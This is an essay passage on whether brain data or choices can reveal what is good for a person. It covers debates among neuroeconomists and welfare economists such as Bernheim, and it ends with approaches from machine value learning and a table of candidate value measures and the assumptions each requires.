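On the standard approach, a person's choices also determine what is good for them. Saying that the woman is better off with fruit means that she would choose it, so a brain signal in favour of fruit cannot show that fruit is better for her. Gul and Pesendorfer accuse neuroeconomists of a therapeutic ambition to improve people's objectives. But they accept that psychology can inspire economic models, as Noahpinion (2015) notes.

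Gul and Pesendorfer also offer an explanation for people who seem to act against their own wishes. American tourists in London often look left before stepping off the kerb, and some walk into traffic coming from the right, though nobody thinks they want to be hit. Gul and Pesendorfer would say that crossing only when the road is clear may not be an option for such a tourist, because he faces a subjective constraint.

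### Replies from neuroeconomics

Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued in 2004 that economists should open the "black box" of the mind, as they had done with the firm. Economists once treated a firm as a formula that turned labour and capital into output, and later studied the contracts inside it. Bernheim finds the comparison misleading because economists looked inside firms to study trade between people, which doesn't happen inside a brain. He also notes that economists have mostly left the physics and engineering of production to others.

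Camerer gives a stronger reply in *The case for mindful economics*. Gul and Pesendorfer had claimed that nobody had observed a parameter of choice through brain imaging. Camerer cites a 2005 experiment by Hsu, himself and three colleagues on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. Participants with less of this aversion had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. The researchers extended this trend to zero activity and predicted a parameter of 0.85 for patients with damage to the region. The patients' choices gave 0.82. Economists had studied ambiguity for decades without predicting that such damage would affect choices.

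Camerer also thinks "constraint" is the wrong word for the tourist, who is able to look right. Psychologists call this kind of slip a Stroop mistake, after a test in which people have to name the colour of a word's ink and tend to read the word instead. Practice makes such mistakes rarer, and Camerer expects a phone call in the middle of the road to make them more common. The psychological description predicts more than the economic one, but both assume that the tourist wants to stay alive, which nobody learned by studying his brain.

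Other critics doubt that economists can rely on choices alone, even if they want to. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, object that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily dismiss some facts about how people process decisions and keep others. According to *How mindless is standard economics really?*, standard economics already uses evidence other than choice, because no choice procedure could reveal everything the theory contains.

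### Where a brain measure gets its authority

Bernheim takes a middle position. He thinks neural data may help economists choose between models and predict choices, including choices that people have no chance to make, but he does not think the data can supply a standard of welfare.

To build a neural index of welfare, a researcher would have to find every brain region that reflects how well a person is doing, separate the relevant signals from the regions' other activity, combine the regions, and then combine the results over time. Suppose she has done all but the last step, and the index for one woman reads 8 tonight and 2 tomorrow if the woman eats cake, and 5 tonight and 6 tomorrow if she eats fruit. Fruit wins by 11 to 10 if both days count equally, but cake wins by 9 to 8 if tomorrow counts half as much, and the recordings do not show how much tomorrow should count.

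Researchers call a kind of brain activity pleasurable only because people choose what produces it or report pleasure while it lasts. Using a region identified by its link with choices to correct people's reports of happiness therefore amounts to trusting choices over reports. If researchers instead identified the region by its link with reports, it can hardly show when those reports are wrong.

Bernheim makes the argument precise by writing E for a person's situation, s for her brain signals, u for her true well-being and h for the happiness she reports:

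u = V(s, E)
h = R(u, s, E)

Researchers can observe E, h and some of s, but not u, V or R. Say the woman rates her evening at 5 after cake and 6 after fruit. Her well-being may also be 5 and 6, in which case her reports are accurate. Or it may be 6 and 5, and she takes off a point for guilt after cake and adds one for pride after fruit. Researchers can't tell which from brain signals, because for each pair of numbers there is a V that produces it from the same signals. In general, whatever her true well-being is, some V and R fit all the observations. This is the problem of compatible pairs again, with reports in place of choices. The problem would go away if reports rose with well-being and depended on nothing else, but Bernheim considers that assumption untenable.

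He therefore gives choices priority over neural measures. If someone always chose A over B, no matter how or when the options were presented, but a neural measure assigned B the higher value, he would suppose that the measure did not capture something that mattered to that person.

Berridge and Robinson's rats without dopamine refused food but still licked their lips at sugar, which makes them a hard case for this rule. Bernheim is writing about people, but a person in that condition might also refuse every meal, and her friends would not conclude that she was better off hungry. They would rely on the signs of pleasure in her face and on their own conviction that starving is bad for her.

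### Ranking options by choices alone

Unlike the person in Bernheim's example, the cake-eater makes choices that conflict. At breakfast she picks fruit for the evening, but in the evening she picks cake. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge welfare in such cases without asking what she really wants. They describe a choice by the options on offer and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting, such as the time of day or the order of a menu, that may affect her choice but that a planner choosing for her would treat as irrelevant. One option then ranks above another if she never chooses the second when the first is available.

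Suppose someone never takes stale bread when she can have cake or fruit. Cake and fruit then both rank above bread, but neither ranks above the other. The same rule works for prices. If she will accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is worded, the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

The ranking cannot be circular, because Bernheim and Rangel assume that she always takes something. If she never took fruit when cake was on offer, never took bread when fruit was, and never took cake when bread was, she could take none of them when offered all three. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion makes finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice.

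This cautious approach can't rank cake against fruit, the one comparison a helper needs. To rank them, the helper has to discard some of the person's choices.

### Discarding mistaken choices

Bernheim would discard a choice if the chooser was not properly informed. Suppose the woman sometimes accepts a dessert and sometimes refuses it, and a friend has to order for her. He knows the dessert contains nuts, and learns that she has accepted it only when nobody told her about them. He should follow her refusals. Bernheim argues that the same holds if she was told but wasn't listening or forgot, or if she misread the label, because in each case she decided without taking the nuts into account.

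Brain evidence could help identify such cases. In another of his examples, a man picks A when he hears the options described and B when part of the description is in writing. If a scan shows damage to the circuits that process what he sees, we would follow his choice of A. We would be using the scan to judge what he knew, while still inferring what he wants from his own choice.

This is nearly neutral in that example, but it assumes that informed choices count for more than uninformed ones. A diner who avoids calorie counts because they spoil his dinner might order a salad if he read them, but he could reasonably deny that ordering the steak was a mistake.

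Bernheim argues that addictive drugs trigger prediction errors directly, so the brain comes to expect too much reward from the cues that go with them. A recovering alcoholic might drink whenever he is with drinkers, yet gladly commit beforehand not to. Bernheim would go by the commitment rather than the drinking, because a distorted forecast probably influenced the decision to drink.

Whether the drinker has a distorted forecast depends on how we interpret the dopamine signal. If it is an expectation of pleasure that the drink never meets, he has something like a false belief. If it is "wanting", as Berridge and Robinson hold, he may know exactly how little he will enjoy the drink and want it anyway. The recordings could be the same in both cases, so anyone who discards his choice as misinformed is assuming that the signal is a belief.

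Attention raises a similar question. Suppose scans show that the woman's brain hardly responds to facts about her health when she chooses in the evening, and hardly responds to the taste of cake when she chooses at breakfast. If ignoring a relevant fact disqualifies a choice, both choices are disqualified and the helper has neither to follow. He can keep the breakfast choice only by judging that health matters more than taste. Bernheim and Rangel mention people who would make the opposite judgement, because they think we appreciate a reward properly only in the moment.

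A helper can avoid some of these judgements by using the scan only as a hint. He can tell the woman what she seems to have overlooked and let her choose again. If she changes her mind, he can follow her new choice. If she doesn't, the scan alone is not a reason to call her mistaken.

### A rational agent inside the person

Economists who remove errors from a person's choices often say they are recovering her true preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that "purifying" preferences in this way presupposes a rational agent inside the person, whose preferences we could see if we corrected for tiredness, craving and inattention. But there may be no such agent. If we took away every psychological influence on the woman's choice of dessert, she might have no preference left.

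Bernheim largely agreed in a paper of the same year. He describes a moment when he is worried about money, pleased with his work, enjoying a glass of wine and scratching a mosquito bite. He has no overall feeling of well-being. If someone asks how he feels overall, he has to weigh these things on the spot, and the weights may depend on the setting. He therefore calls "true preferences" a fiction, though one that may be useful for describing behaviour. He also points out that the usual definitions are circular, because they define mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences and infer true preferences from choices that are not mistakes.

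Bernheim thinks that his test for errors still works. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers that it holds bananas, but it holds pears. She likes apples better than pears, and the red box holds apples. We don't need to imagine an ideal Norma to say that she chose the wrong box, because her mistake is about what the boxes contain. Bernheim distinguishes such indirect judgements, about the means to an outcome, from direct judgements about the outcomes a person cares about for their own sake. He finds nothing in economic research that shows a direct judgement to be wrong.

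This reply works well when the facts are simple, such as what a box contains. But the cake-eater knows what cake is. If she gives pleasure more weight in the evening than at breakfast, she has made no factual mistake to correct, and Bernheim's method does not rank cake against fruit. He accepts that some comparisons will stay unresolved.

### Two responses from machine value learning

Researchers who want machines to learn what people value cannot always leave such comparisons open, because a machine that acts for the woman has to choose what to serve her. Armstrong adds explicit assumptions until they determine the labels. He starts from people's mental models, the pictures of the world they use when they think about what to do. If a person compares two situations that differ in one respect and judges one better, Armstrong counts that judgement as a partial preference. Examples include wishing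 to be rich rather than poor and the woman's thought at breakfast that last night's cake was a mistake.

He would ignore judgements formed under extreme conditions, such as after brain surgery, and combine the rest into one utility function. Stronger preferences get more weight, and preferences about preferences can change the weights. Suppose a woman's wish for cake has a strength of 6 and her wish for health a strength of 4, and she also wishes that she cared less about cake. If the procedure lets this wish halve the weight on cake, health wins 4 to 3. If it lets the wish cut the weight by only a quarter, cake wins 4.5 to 4.

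Armstrong admits that such choices of procedure are somewhat arbitrary. He is aiming for an adequate result and hopes that different starting points will lead to different but acceptable ones. One reader doubted that the method could handle someone who values conscious happiness but cannot say which physical systems are conscious. The same reader worried that many people have terrible ideas about how to revise their own values. Armstrong answered that he would then give more weight to their ordinary preferences. A neuroscientist would also have to identify the judgements in the brain before anyone could combine them, which again requires labels.

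The other response is that there are no actual preferences left to find. A person is a collection of atoms, and she has wants only under a description that leaves out most of the detail. That description comes from whoever is modelling her. Once designers have chosen how to model people, there is no further fact about her preferences to check the result against, so the best they can do is model people as people want to be modelled.

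On this view some models are better than others, since the woman would reject one on which she cares only about stamps. The task also involves more than prediction, since a machine that aimed only at accuracy might describe her cell by cell without mentioning wants. But the view has trouble with the insincere woman, who enjoys the approval she gets for talking about health and might like any machine to model her as caring about it. Designers would have to decide whether that wish counts, and they would already need a model of her to learn how she wants to be modelled.

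### The assumption behind each candidate

An observer can, in principle, measure or construct each candidate below. The last column lists what the observer must assume before calling that candidate the person's values.

| Candidate | What the observer has | What he must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons in the OFC | Firing that follows subjective value | The choices that set the scale show what she cares about |
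| Common currency | One signal for unlike goods | The exchange rates are her own and do not come from the question or the menu |
| Innate reward signal | What her brain treats as good for learning | She values whatever trains her wants |
| Learned predictions | The reward she has come to expect | Experience has taught her what is worth having |
| The planner's outcomes | The worth she assigns to likely results | Her deliberate goals outrank her instincts and habits |
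| Predictions that resist evidence | Expectations that she acts on and does not revise | They are wishes and not stubborn beliefs |
| "Wanting" | The pull of a cue | Attraction shows concern, even if she wishes it away |
| "Liking" | Reactions to a pleasant taste | Only pleasure matters, and she feels this one |
| Endorsement | What she accepts after thinking it over | Her reflection is sincere and outranks her impulses |
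| The far-sighted self | Plans, and activity that helps her keep to them | The plan is better for her than the lapse |
| The vmPFC | Ratings and choices after damage | Steady ratings show values and erratic choices show errors |
| A trained decoder | Predictions of a label | The label shows her values, and the same activity means the same thing in new cases |
| Informed choices | Her choices without the misinformed ones | He knows which facts matter and when she has grasped them |
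| Judgements in her mental models | Comparisons she makes in thought | He can recognise them and has the right rule for combining them |
| A good model of her | A description in terms of wants | The way she wants to be modelled is the right standard |
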